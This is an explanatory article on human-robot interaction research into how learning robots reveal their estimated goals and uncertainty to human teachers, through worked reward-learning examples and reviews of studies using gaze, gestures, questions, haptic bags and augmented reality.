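# How robots show what they have learned so that people can correct them

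## Why a robot's teacher cannot see what it has learned

People can teach a robot a task by showing it what to do instead of programming it. Suppose someone wants a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a desk that has a laptop on it. She takes hold of the arm and guides it across the desk. Roboticists call such an example of the task a demonstration, and they call guiding the arm by hand kinesthetic teaching. The robot estimates what she wants from the demonstration and uses that estimate later, when the cup and the laptop are in other places.

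The estimate is a set of numbers in the robot's software. The teacher can see the arm move, but she normally cannot see these numbers. If the arm repeats her route correctly, she will probably assume the robot has learned the lesson, although the numbers may be wrong in a way that would show only at a different desk. A branch of human-robot interaction research therefore looks for ways a robot can show its estimate, or how uncertain that estimate is, early enough for a person to correct it.

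*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) lists three common teaching signals besides demonstrations: corrections, where the teacher changes something the robot is doing; evaluations, where she scores what it does; and rankings, where she puts several of its attempts in order. With all four kinds of signal, the teacher cannot see the robot's estimate.

### Rewards, features and beliefs

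Many of these methods describe what a person wants by a reward function, also called an objective: a rule that scores behaviour. The robot chooses the behaviour it expects to score highest. What the rule scores are features, the measurable aspects of behaviour, such as the length of the cup's path, its distance from the laptop or its tilt. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts. In the usual linear form, the reward of a path is

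R = θ·φ

where φ is the list of the path's feature values and θ the list of weights. The dot means that the robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Inferring θ from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The mapping from situations to actions that the robot ends up following is its policy. Some robots learn a policy straight from demonstrations without any reward function in between, which leaves the teacher with even less to inspect, since the policy is then typically a neural network with thousands of parameters.

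Human teachers are not perfectly consistent, so the robot needs some assumption about how their choices relate to their wishes. The standard one is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice under θ)

The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option.

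A single demonstration rarely pins down θ, so the robot can keep a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the reward functions it considers possible. After each choice it observes, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(choice | θ) × old belief in θ

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) applies this scheme to people who push a robot arm while it carries a coffee mug. The robot treats a push as evidence about θ and changes the rest of its motion accordingly, whereas earlier controllers treated a push as a disturbance and went back to the planned path once the person let go. The full belief is hard to compute while the arm is moving, so the method keeps only the most probable θ. As a result, the robot can show people its best guess but not how sure it is.

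The teacher's mental model is what she thinks the robot has learned and what she expects it to do. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from her answers to questionnaires and her predictions of the robot's behaviour.

### One demonstration, two explanations

A small calculation shows how the robot's belief and the teacher's mental model come apart. Let the reward for carrying the cup be

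R = −length + w × clearance

with both quantities in metres and clearance meaning the distance between the cup's path and the laptop. The robot considers two possible values of w. If w = 0, the laptop does not matter. If w = 2, a metre of clearance is worth two metres of extra travel. The robot starts with a belief of 50/50 and assumes β = 5. In each of two scenes there is a straight route and a detour.

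| Scene | Route | Length | Clearance | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching scene | Straight | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Teaching scene | Detour | 1.3 m | 0.5 m | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Laptop near the path | Straight | 1.0 m | 0.1 m | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Laptop near the path | Detour | 1.3 m | 0.4 m | −1.3 | −0.5 |

In the teaching scene, the laptop stands well out of the way, and the teacher guides the arm along the straight route. This route beats the detour by 0.3 under w = 0, and by the same amount under w = 2 because both routes clear the laptop by half a metre. The noisily rational model therefore gives her choice the same probability in both cases, 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.3)), or about 0.82. Bayes' rule multiplies both halves of the belief by 0.82, so the belief stays at 50/50 however many times she repeats the demonstration in this scene.

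Now somebody moves the laptop close to the straight path. A robot with w = 0 goes straight and carries the coffee past the laptop at a distance of 10 cm, while a robot with w = 2 takes the detour. For the robot she taught, both routes have an expected reward of −0.9, averaged over its belief, so it has no preference between them. How near the coffee comes to the laptop will depend on an incidental detail of the planning software, such as which route it evaluates first.

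The teacher could not have foreseen this. She cares about the laptop, and the arm stayed half a metre away from it during the lesson, so her mental model of the robot may well include "stays clear of laptops". Testing the robot at the same desk would not reveal the mistake. The usual measure of a learning error is regret, the reward lost by acting on a wrong reward function instead of the right one. If the true weight is 2 and the robot acts on 0, the regret is 0.3 in the second scene but zero in the teaching scene, where the robot behaves faultlessly despite the wrong weight.

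A demonstration in the second scene would help. If she takes the detour there, the robot's belief that w = 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.82, and a second detour brings it to 0.95. (A robot that already knows its weight can also use such a scene to inform an observer.) But she would not think of moving the laptop unless she already knew that the robot was unsure about it.

### Confident and wrong

In the example so far, the robot is at least correctly unsure, but real teaching can leave it in a worse position. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a similar situation, in which a person demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup over a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes the laptop at varying distances. She cares about the laptop but cannot control everything at once. From the demonstrations alone, the robot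 cannot tell this apart from indifference.

They replace the single β with one for each feature, which measures how much care the person took over that feature. If a feature's β is near zero, her demonstrations carry no information about its weight.

This problem arises even in a scene that should be informative. In the second scene, a teacher whose true weight is 2 but who is watching only the length of the path (β = 5 for length and β = 0 for clearance) goes straight with probability 0.82. A robot that assumes β = 5 for everything will treat her straight run as evidence that the laptop does not matter, and its belief in w = 0 rises to 0.82. After a second straight run the belief rises to 0.95, so extra teaching has made the robot more certain of the wrong answer. *Asking Smarter Questions*, an October 2026 follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu, describes how a robot that chooses its questions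 based on such a belief has to use the first of them to undo the mistake.

The choice of what to show therefore matters. Displaying only the robot's uncertainty would help the first teacher but mislead the second, whose robot has little uncertainty left. The second teacher needs to see the robot's estimate, which puts a weight near zero on something she cares about.

The robot may also have no feature for what she has in mind. If she wants the arm to avoid the laptop only when the cup is open, but the robot's features do not register whether a cup is open, it will learn the same rule for open and closed cups. No belief over w can then represent what she wants, and a display of w would not tell her why.

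### The teaching loop

Teaching rarely ends after one demonstration. The teacher shows the task, and the robot updates its estimate and shows her part of it. She compares this with what she wants and corrects the robot, and they repeat these steps. Baraka and colleagues include this exchange in their definition of human-interactive robot learning, which requires both that the person influence the robot and that the robot act or communicate in ways that influence what the person does next.

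The calculation above gives a rough idea of how much the showing step helps. A second demonstration at the original desk does not change the robot's belief. If the robot first tells the teacher that it cannot tell whether the laptop matters, she can push the laptop towards the path and give the second demonstration there, which moves the belief to 0.82. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, a 2025 summary of five years of his group's work, Losey argues more generally that today's learning robots are black boxes to their teachers, and that people who know what the robot does and does not understand can focus on the part where it struggles.

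Corrections can also be ambiguous. Suppose the robot takes the straight route past the nearby laptop and the teacher pushes its arm over to the detour. Her push increases the clearance by 0.3 m, but it also makes the path 0.3 m longer. The simplest update rule in the 2021 paper by Losey and colleagues changes every weight in proportion to how much its feature changed. A robot that was also learning the weight on length would therefore infer that clearance matters more, as she intended, but also that short paths matter less, which she did not intend. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and they address it by letting each push update only the weight of the feature the person most probably meant to change. In practice, that is roughly the feature that changed most. Here both changed by 0.3 m, so the robot's choice would depend on how the designer had scaled the two features.

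Another remedy is to correct the robot's surroundings instead of its motion. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the robot's motion unchanged while a person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the edit. They tested this with a laptop next to a cup that the robot did not need to avoid. None of their models identified the laptop as the object that mattered from corrections to the arm. From edits that moved the laptop, one model came close to the right answer, two others marked far too wide an area as forbidden, and an older method failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves, and they leave it to a future user study to test whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop,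 or do it cleanly.

### What motion gives away and what a robot shows on purpose

A robot can inform its teacher even if nobody designed it to. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) divides the field into implicit and explicit communication. In implicit communication, the teacher watches the robot act, answers its questions or feels it resist her push, and draws her own conclusions. The information is a side effect of a procedure that engineers designed for efficient learning. In explicit communication, the designers extract a signal from what the robot has learned and present it to the teacher, for instance as a sentence, a highlighted region on a screen or a vibration at the wrist.

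Losey also uses "implicit" for motions and questions that a robot selects to reveal what it has learned, so "incidental" and "deliberate" are clearer terms. Communication is incidental when the arm takes a path because that path scores highest, and deliberate when the arm exaggerates its path so that an onlooker can tell what it has learned, though both consist only of movement.

Incidental communication takes no extra effort, and it can be informative. If the teacher happens to see the arm pass 10 cm from the laptop, she knows at once that something is wrong. But she depends on luck to see a scene that reveals the problem. At the original desk, a robot with w = 0 and one with w = 2 move identically, so she cannot learn which one she has by watching it there.

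People also misread a robot's motion. The survey ends with a case study in which 12 participants taught a robot arm to fit the legs onto a small chair, intervening by hand whenever they thought it was going wrong. In one condition they could judge only from the arm's movement. In two others the robot also displayed the points it was heading for and whether it was confident about them. Habibian and colleagues report that, with movement alone, participants mistook the robot's intended subtask 35% of the time. One participant saw the arm reach for the leftmost leg and redirected it towards the rightmost, which taught it about a step it was not attempting. With the displays nobody made this mistake, and the robot afterwards placed the legs more accurately.

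This is good evidence that a robot's motion is an unreliable guide, even to something as simple as which leg comes next. It is weaker evidence about whether participants understood what the robot had learned. The displays marked the robot's next target directly, so a perfect score on naming it is not very surprising. The study also did not test whether participants could predict what the robot would do with the parts laid out differently, which is the kind of prediction the laptop example requires. The sample was small, with twelve participants from one university, eight of whom had interacted with a robot before.

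Deliberate communication also requires someone to design the signal and the teacher to interpret it while she is busy teaching. Losey reports that a game-theoretic analysis from his group found it is not worth the effort when the possible improvement in performance is negligible, or when the person struggles to understand what the robot is trying to convey. For example, a robot that will only work at the desk where it was taught has no need to signal its uncertainty about w.

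When it helps for a robot to show what it has learned, the timing affects what the teacher can do with the information. During teaching, the arm can signal that it is uncertain about the laptop while her hand is still on it, and she can resolve this with one more demonstration. Before acting, it can show the route it has planned for the new desk. She can easily object to a line drawn 10 cm from her laptop without understanding weights or beliefs, but she learns only about this desk. After a failure, the coffee may already be on the keyboard, and she needs to know the cause. The robot may have given clearance no weight, or it may have given it plenty of weight and misjudged where the laptop stood. Another demonstration would fix only the first problem.

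## Gaze, gestures and questions in early teachable robots

It is easiest for a robot to show what it has learned during the lesson, because the teacher does not have to stop and test it and the robot needs only a head that can turn or an arm that can point. By the mid-2000s, researchers were trying this with learners much simpler than the arm in the laptop example.

### A learner that looks before it acts

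In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) used a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie is a simulated robot that learns to bake a cake by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to prefer those that lead to reward. The player supplies the rewards by dragging the mouse up for a positive one and down for a negative one.

In a first experiment with 18 players, 15 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. These rewards made little sense as feedback on Sophie's last action, so Thomaz took them as hints about what to pick up next. She then let players give hints separately, by right-clicking an object to make Sophie choose an action that involved it. With hints, Sophie needed fewer actions and failed less often. But a hint did not help if Sophie would have done the right thing anyway, and players could not see when that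 was the case.

Thomaz used gaze to show the player which actions Sophie is considering and how uncertain it is. Sophie keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow each available action. Before acting, it finds every action whose estimate is within a fixed margin of the best one and looks at the object involved in each for one second. If the player clicks on an object, Sophie picks at random among the actions involving it. Otherwise it chooses at random, favouring actions with higher estimates. Sophie glances once when it has a clear favourite, but looks around the kitchen for four seconds when it has four equally good options.

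The game went on the web, where Thomaz compared players whose Sophie used gaze with players whose Sophie did not. Both groups could give rewards and hints, and the statistical test implies that they had 53 players in total. She counted Sophie as uncertain when it had at least three options, out of a maximum of five. With gaze, 48% of the hints came at such moments, compared with 36% without it. The rest came when Sophie had only one or two options and hardly needed a hint.

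The rise from 36% to 48% is a modest shift in the right direction. Its p-value of .027 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would put it slightly above the usual threshold of .05. A difference in waiting time could also explain the rise. The gazing Sophie waited longer when it had more options, while the other Sophie always waited the same time, so players who saw the gaze had longer to click when a hint was useful. The study compared when people gave hints, and did not test whether Sophie learned faster as a result.

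Thomaz gave similar cues to a physical robot, Leonardo, whose face has more than 20 motors. Leonardo pricks up its ears when someone speaks, leans forward with a hand to its ear if it could not parse the sentence, and glances at the teacher more often while performing a task it is unsure of. She reports that such cues significantly improved sessions in which people taught Leonardo the names of three buttons and had it switch them on. When the face continuously displayed the robot's overall state, it showed an average expression nearly all the time, so Thomaz switched to full expressions that lasted two or three seconds and then faded.

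### Simon's questions

Sophie's gaze shows the player which options the learner is considering, but the player still has to work out what it needs. A learner can tell the player directly by asking a question. In active learning, the learner picks examples for a teacher to label, and its choices show where it is uncertain. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) tried this with Simon, a humanoid upper body with an expressive head and ears that light up.

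Simon had to learn four pictures, each made of two paper shapes from a set of 24 that differed in colour, shape and size. A "snowman", for example, was a small circle above a large one. The teacher laid out two shapes and told Simon that they made a snowman, told it that they didn't, or asked it whether they did.

Simon keeps a list of the rules that best fit the examples so far. In a simplified case, the teacher shows it single shapes and has "red" in mind. If she starts with a small red circle, seven rules fit: "red", "small", "circle" and every combination of them. If she then shows a small green circle and says no, the three rules that do not mention red drop out. A large red circle and a small red square, both labelled yes, leave only "red". To choose a question, Simon applies each remaining rule to the possible examples and asks about one where the yes and no results are most evenly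 split, since either answer will then eliminate about half the rules.

In the laptop example, the same procedure would lead the robot to ask about the scene with the laptop near the path, where its two possible weights give different results.

Simon could not yet speak or move the shapes, so it asked by gesture. It pointed at one of the two shapes in front of it, looked towards a group of shapes at the edge of the table and lit its ears in a colour. For example, pointing at the lower shape, looking at the small circles and lighting its ears red meant "Can we put the small red circle here?" When the teacher tested it, Simon nodded, shook its head or shrugged, and it could combine a shrug with a nod or a headshake.

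Nine people took part in the pilot study. Seven taught a version of Simon that asked questions and shrugged, and two taught a version that did neither. The experimenters told the first group that Simon might try to communicate, but not which gestures to expect. Five of the seven did not realise that it was asking for particular shapes. One interpretation was that its red ears meant it was angry.

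| Group | People | Accuracy | Teaching time | Examples that taught Simon nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 93.75% | 20.3 min | 12.2% (one person) |
| Received no questions | 2 | 79.52% | 24.6 min | 15.6% |
| Misread the questions | 5 | 70.76% | 31.9 min | 29.7% |

Dividing accuracy by time gives an efficiency of about 4.6 percentage points a minute for those who understood, 3.2 for those who received no questions and 2.2 for those who misread them. (The efficiency values in the paper are four to five times higher, but they put the groups in the same order.)

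Chao and colleagues point out that, with nine participants, none of these results are statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair, because participants' own understanding determined whether they were in the first group or the third, and people who quickly decode a robot's gestures may simply be better teachers. One participant provides a slightly better test, because he worked out what the gestures meant only when teaching the third picture. Simon learned his third and fourth pictures perfectly, while the first two averaged 75%, if the group's accuracy is a plain average over its eight lessons. But the participant had also had more practice by the third picture.

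The third row of the table is the worrying one because people who misread the gestures did worse than people who saw none. Chao and colleagues suspect that the first group stopped keeping track of what they had already shown because Simon seemed to be doing that for them. The two people without questions knew they were on their own and worked through the shapes systematically.

### Who leads the lesson

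The two people who understood Simon would both have liked a more active role. One followed all its requests and was glad that it could work out what it needed to know. But when the questions stopped, he was sceptical and tested Simon many times, and he occasionally added examples it had not asked for, just in case. The other thought Simon's strategy inefficient because each question changed only one of the two shapes, and he said he sometimes wanted to "disobey". The two people whose Simon never asked anything wished that it would, or that they could ask it what it did not understand.

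The last suggestion is a possible compromise, since a robot that asks questions only when invited leaves the teacher in charge. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, by the same three researchers, followed later in 2010. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, cite both papers for the observation that people lose control of the teaching when the robot asks the questions, which can leave them frustrated and disengaged.

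A robot can also vary what it asks for. Huang and colleagues credit *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, a 2012 paper by Cakmak and Thomaz, with the idea of mixing several kinds of question, and they name three. In the laptop example, a label query would be "Was it all right to carry the cup past the laptop like that?" A demonstration query would be "How would you carry the cup with the laptop here?", and a feature query would be "Does the distance from the laptop matter?" The answer to the feature query bears directly on the weight and does not depend on how carefully the teacher demonstrates. However, the robot can ask it only if it already has a feature for that distance and can put it into words.

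There is also a theoretical argument against leaving all the choices to the robot. *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, by Cakmak and Thomaz, points out that a learner that picks its own examples can never learn faster than one with an ideal teacher. The paper's example is a "house", a pink triangle above a square, where three of the six features matter. The ideal teacher first shows a house, which leaves 64 possible rules, and then another house that differs in the three features that don't matter, which leaves 8. She then shows three pairs of shapes that are not houses, each with one important feature changed, which reduce the number of rules to 4, then 2, then 1.

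People do not manage this without help. Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach Simon what a house was, without advice. Of these, 22 began with a house, but only two showed a house that cut the list of possible rules by a factor of eight. Only about a third of the negative examples (non-houses) were as informative as they could have been, and most people stopped before Simon had narrowed the list to a single rule. In a second experiment, people who had gone through the ideal strategy with the experimenters could teach much faster. Cakmak and Thomaz conclude that a robot can help teachers most with choosing negative examples.

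The house is an easy case because Simon starts with no assumptions about it. If a learner already has a wrong assumption, the teacher needs to know what it is before she can choose a good example.

### Predicting the teacher's next action

Huang and colleagues let the teacher choose the examples and have the robot show her its predictions. In their tidying task, the teacher puts each object in one of three bins, and the robot has to learn her sorting rule. When she picks up an object, the robot looks at the bin where it predicts the object belongs. If that bin is wrong, she learns that the robot's estimate of her rule is wrong, without interrupting the lesson.

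The prediction comes from the robot's belief and the noisily rational model. For each action a that the teacher could take, the robot averages over all the weights θ it considers possible:

P(a) = Σ P(a | θ) × belief in θ

It then signals the most probable action, and the speed of the signal stands for its confidence:

speed = top speed × P(most probable action)

This form assumes that the outcome of an action is certain, as it is when someone drops an object into a bin.

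Suppose the robot in the laptop example looks along the route it expects the teacher to take, turning its head at a speed proportional to that route's probability. At the original desk, both possible weights predict the straight route with probability 0.82. A robot with a 50/50 belief therefore turns its head at 82% of top speed, exactly as fast as a robot that is certain of the weight, so the teacher cannot see its doubt about the laptop. The doubt becomes visible when the laptop is near the path, because the two weights then make opposite predictions, each route gets a probability of 0.50, and the head turns at half speed.

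After two careless demonstrations, a robot is 95% sure that the laptop does not matter. In the second scene, it predicts the straight route with probability 0.79 and looks that way at nearly the same speed as a robot that is certain. That speed would reassure the teacher, but she can see from the direction of the gaze that the robot is wrong. She can therefore catch a confident robot's mistake this way if she happens to choose a scene where the mistake affects the route.

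Before recruiting participants, Huang and colleagues simulated ideal teachers who knew how the robot updated its belief, but not what it believed at the start or which features it had. Without feedback, these teachers greatly overestimated how much the robot had learned. With feedback, they judged it accurately in most conditions. Feedback helped the robot learn more only when its problem was a wrong starting belief. When the robot lacked a necessary feature, no choice of examples could make up for that, but feedback could still alert the teacher to the problem.

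### Three learners online

The online study tested whether this also holds for people. Huang and colleagues recruited 87 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The objects lay in two rings around the bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The learner was an animated figure that moved to the bin it guessed was correct and stated that guess in words. Each participant taught it once without this feedback and once with it.

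The learner came in three versions, and each participant taught only one. The first started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. The second had a uniform prior, which made every rule equally likely at the start. The third had no feature for shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule.

| Learner | Effect of feedback on what it learned | Effect on the teacher's estimate of what it had learned |
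|---|---|---|
| Biased prior | Learned more | No significant change |
| Uniform prior | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
| Shape feature missing | Learned less | More accurate for the outer-ring rule |

Huang and colleagues calculated the values in the last column by subtracting the learner's actual performance on each rule from the teacher's rating of that performance. They call the difference "mental model discrepancy".

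In the first version, people saw the learner head for the nearest bin with outer-ring objects and responded by showing it more of them. They did the same in the third version, where more examples could not help. These teachers gave significantly more examples than they did without feedback, and kept trying to teach the shape rule until they realised they couldn't. The extra examples probably did some harm, because a learner that cannot detect shape has to fit them using some other feature, which may spoil what it has learned about the inner ring. The teachers ended up with a worse learner but understood its limits better, which may be the better outcome for someone deciding whether to rely on a robot.

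Everyone taught without feedback first, because Huang and colleagues thought that seeing the feedback would reveal how the learner worked. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since practice should have helped with all three learners and only the biased one improved.

Another group saw the figure move at a constant speed, which showed its guess but not its confidence. These participants taught just as well. They tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule, perhaps because it always looked equally sure. But they found it easier to tell when to stop and were happier to teach it again. Huang and colleagues suggest that a constant speed was easier to interpret.

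### Gaze on a real robot

For the second study, they moved the task to a real table with a PR2, a two-armed research robot, as the learner. It signalled only by turning its head towards the bin, at varying speeds. They used only the biased prior, where feedback had helped most. They did not explain the head movements to participants, because they wanted to see whether people would understand them naturally. The 17 participants were students aged 18 to 26, and each again taught first without feedback and then with it.

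Nine participants realised that the robot's gaze was related to its belief about the sorting rule. The others thought it was looking at where the object had come from or acknowledging the example, since a look down at the bin in front of it resembles a nod. The nine showed the robot more outer-ring objects when it used gaze, and it learned more from them. Their estimates of its knowledge also improved, though only for the inner-ring rule. None of this happened with the other eight. Hardly anyone noticed that the robot's head moved at varying speeds.

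The eight people did say that gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching, although their estimates were no more accurate than before. A questionnaire asking whether the gaze was helpful would therefore have missed the problem.

Huang and colleagues say the PR2 results should count only as trends, because the sample was small and consisted entirely of students. As with Simon, the groups depended on which participants understood, so the nine may have differed from the eight in other ways too.

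### Making the signal readable

In the Simon pilot and the PR2 study, nobody explained the signals, and 13 of the 24 people who saw them misunderstood them. The obvious remedy is to tell the teacher what a signal means before the lesson, but neither study tested this, and Huang and colleagues leave it to future work. But explaining a gaze takes only one sentence. The online learner, which reported its guesses, also helped people overall, without the results having to be split between those who had understood and those who had not.

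Research on how children learn from adults suggests why an explanation might be necessary. *Pragmatic frames for teaching and learning in human-robot interaction* (Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues, 2016) describes a mother and child reading a picture book. The mother points to a picture and asks what it is, the child answers, and she supplies the right word. Because the routine hardly varies, the child can predict the next step and knows which part is new. Simon's teachers had no such routine to help them recognise that a look, a pointing arm and a pair of coloured ears together meant a question.

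A robot needs a separate, easily noticed signal to show its confidence. Varying movement speed did not improve the teaching online, and almost nobody noticed it on the PR2. Leonardo's face had a similar problem when it was used to show every shade of the robot's state. Simon's shrug worked better. Some people who missed the robot's questions still understood from the shrug that it was unsure. By the time of Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments, Simon could speak, and it said "I don't know" when the rules on its list conflicted strongly about an example.

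## Showing uncertainty with touch and augmented reality during a demonstration

When someone guides a robot's arm by hand, she is watching the gripper and using both hands, so she can easily miss a signal from the robot's head or from a screen across the room. To make the signal easier to notice, researchers have tried putting it in inflatable bags around the robot's arm, in a wristband, or in an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on her view of the table. The robot first has to work out where it is unsure.

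### Three models at two points of a path

A common way to estimate a robot's uncertainty is to train several neural networks on the same demonstrations, each starting from different random settings, and compare their predictions. The networks learn to predict nearly the same movement where the demonstrations make the right one clear, but their predictions can differ where the demonstrations give little guidance. The robot uses the standard deviation of the predictions, which measures how widely they spread around their average, as its uncertainty.

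Suppose three models have learned to carry the coffee cup, and each predicts how many centimetres the arm should steer away from the laptop in its next movement. Every demonstration passed through point A. Point B is beside the laptop, which somebody has moved since the demonstrations.

| Point | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.0 cm | 0.16 cm |
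| B | 0 cm | 0 cm | 6 cm | 2.0 cm | 2.83 cm |

At B, two models predict a straight path and the third predicts a swerve. Their average is a 2 cm swerve, which none of them predicts, so showing only the average would mislead the teacher.

The designer can turn the last column into a continuous signal or an alert. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, chose a continuous one. The air pressure in their plastic bags rises steadily with the robot's uncertainty, from 1 psi (pound per square inch) at 0% to 3 psi at 100%. If a standard deviation of 4 cm counts as 100%, then

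pressure = 1 + 2 × (standard deviation / 4 cm)

which gives 1.08 psi at A and 2.41 psi at B. An alert needs only a threshold. With a threshold of 1 cm, the robot would stay silent at A and alert the teacher at B. Both the 4 cm and the 1 cm are the designer's choices, and the teacher would feel something different if they changed.

The bag stays flat whenever the models agree, even if their prediction is wrong. For example, after the careless demonstrations described earlier, all three models may predict 0 cm at B. The bag will then stay flat while the cup passes close to the laptop.

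### Alerting the teacher when the doubt matters

A robot can also be unsure about something that makes no difference yet. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) designed an alert that the robot gives only when its uncertainty starts to matter. In their study, people steered a robot arm with a joystick instead of holding it. The robot had a short list of possible goals, such as the upper and lower shelf, and used the noisily rational model to update the probability of each.

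At each moment, the robot compares the movement it is about to make with the best movement for each goal g:

C = Σ b(g) × [Q(best movement for g) − Q(robot's movement)]

Here b(g) is the robot's belief in goal g, and Q is the negative squared distance to that goal after the movement. C is therefore roughly the regret the robot expects from its next step. When C passes a threshold, the robot alerts the teacher.

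For example, a robot might consider two shelves 30 cm apart equally likely targets and approach midway between them in 1 cm steps. From a metre away, the routes to the two shelves almost coincide, and C is about 2.2 cm². At 20 cm, C has risen to 10 cm², although the robot's belief is still 50/50. With a threshold of 5 cm², the teacher could do something else until the robot has to choose a shelf.

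A wristband alerts the teacher by squeezing the wrist, then vibrates to suggest a direction in which to push the robot. The robot picks the direction for which it expects the teacher's response to reduce its uncertainty most. If the possible goals are two shelves, one above the other, the motors at the top and bottom of the band vibrate, because a push up or down would show which shelf the teacher means and a sideways push would not. Meanwhile, a headset shows the paths to all the goals that the robot still considers likely. Each path becomes more orange as the robot grows more confident in it and fades out as the robot grows less confident.

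Ten people tried this on four tasks while playing a computer game that made them look away from the robot. Each person used the headset alone, the wristband alone, both together, and a computer screen that displayed the robot's belief and a text alert. People spent the least time on the joystick when they used both devices together. The headset alone did not save significant time compared with the screen. People scored higher in the game whenever they wore the wristband, presumably because they did not have to keep checking the robot.

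Mullen and colleagues also report that the combination gave the highest teaching efficiency, which they define as the robot's final belief in the correct goal divided by the teacher's time on the joystick. But a shorter time raises this ratio even if the robot ends up no surer of the goal, so the result is good evidence that people taught faster but weaker evidence that the robot learned more. Some participants found the headset uncomfortable, and the researchers suggest, without having tested it, that an ordinary screen plus the wristband might do about as well.

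### What the headset added in the chair study

The chair-assembly study by Habibian and colleagues used a similar pair of devices with a robot that people corrected by hand. The robot trained an ensemble of models and was classed as unsure when the standard deviation of their predicted movements exceeded 0.45. One display used spheres on a screen to mark the points the robot was heading for, green if it was confident and red if it was unsure. The other used a headset to place markers at the same points in the room, and a wristband that inflated when the robot approached one it was unsure about.

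Both displays improved the robot's accuracy with the chair legs, but the headset and wristband improved it more than the screen did (p < .001). This gain in what the robot learned was measured by the distance between its gripper and the actual chair parts.

In the questionnaires, only the screen significantly raised people's ratings of how well the robot learned and how much they trusted it, compared with movement alone. People also liked the screen best on average, and several complained that the headset was heavy. A designer who relied on the questionnaires would probably have chosen the screen, even though the robot learned less accurately with it.

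It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from showing uncertainty, because no condition showed the robot's targets without the confidence signal. The headset and wristband were also never used separately, so their effects cannot be separated.

### Wrapping the signal around the arm

Teachers can feel a signal in the robot's arm with their hands, without wearing a headset. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues wrapped a section of the arm in bags made of plastic tubing sealed into 2.5 cm squares. The squares keep the bags thin and give them a texture that people can feel.

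The first test measured how finely people could distinguish pressures. Ten participants felt a covered pipe and compared various pressures with 2 psi. On average, they needed a difference of about 0.23 psi to pick the higher pressure 75% of the time. In the laptop example, that corresponds to a change of nearly half a centimetre in the standard deviation, so the teacher could easily tell A from B. But the test conditions were favourable, because the pipe lay still on a table. In a follow-up with usable data from nine participants, people took 25 seconds on average to compare two pressures, and a teacher guiding an arm has much less time.

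For the first teaching study, the researchers trained a robot on five expert demonstrations of each of three tidying tasks, leaving out either the first or the last part of the task. Ten people then guided the arm through each whole task to find where the robot was unsure, and afterwards demonstrated only that part. They felt the uncertainty in the bags on the arm or in a bag on the table, or read it as a percentage on a screen.

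With the bags on the arm, the second demonstration was shorter than in either other condition. People also found the missing part more accurately than with the bag on the table, but not significantly more accurately than with the screen (p = .287). Even so, the robot's uncertainty fell further than with the screen. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), an earlier account of the same experiment, Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues explain that this was probably because people kept pausing to look at the screen, which left stops in the demonstration the robot learned from.

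The researchers call this fall in uncertainty "improvement", but it shows only that the robot became more confident. They did not report whether it then tidied the table better. Some participants also doubted the signal when it came early in the task. One asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?" The bag's signal was correct, but it clashed with what the person expected of a robot.

The second teaching study tested whether the bags could also show what kind of help the robot needed. Twelve people guided a different arm through a mock welding task in which three features mattered: the tool's height, its angle and its distance from the edge of the table. In one layout, each feature had its own place on the arm. In the other, every place had three narrow bags side by side, one per feature, so people could feel all three signals wherever they held the arm.

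In a separate perception test, ten people had identified the fullest bag slightly more often when the bags were far apart (96% of the time) than when they were close together (93%), though they took three seconds longer. During teaching, however, people had to move their hands along the arm to find the spread-out signals, and their demonstrations improved less than with all three signals in one place. Eight people chose the compact layout as their favourite, four chose the screen, and nobody chose the spread-out layout.

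People taught faster with the compact bags than with the screen, but their demonstrations improved about equally with both. The researchers measured improvement by how much closer a demonstration came to an ideal path they had chosen. They also randomised which feature the robot signalled on each stretch of the path. The study therefore tests how well people can follow the signals, but not whether a robot's own estimate of its uncertainty would guide them just as well.

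### Showing successes and failures

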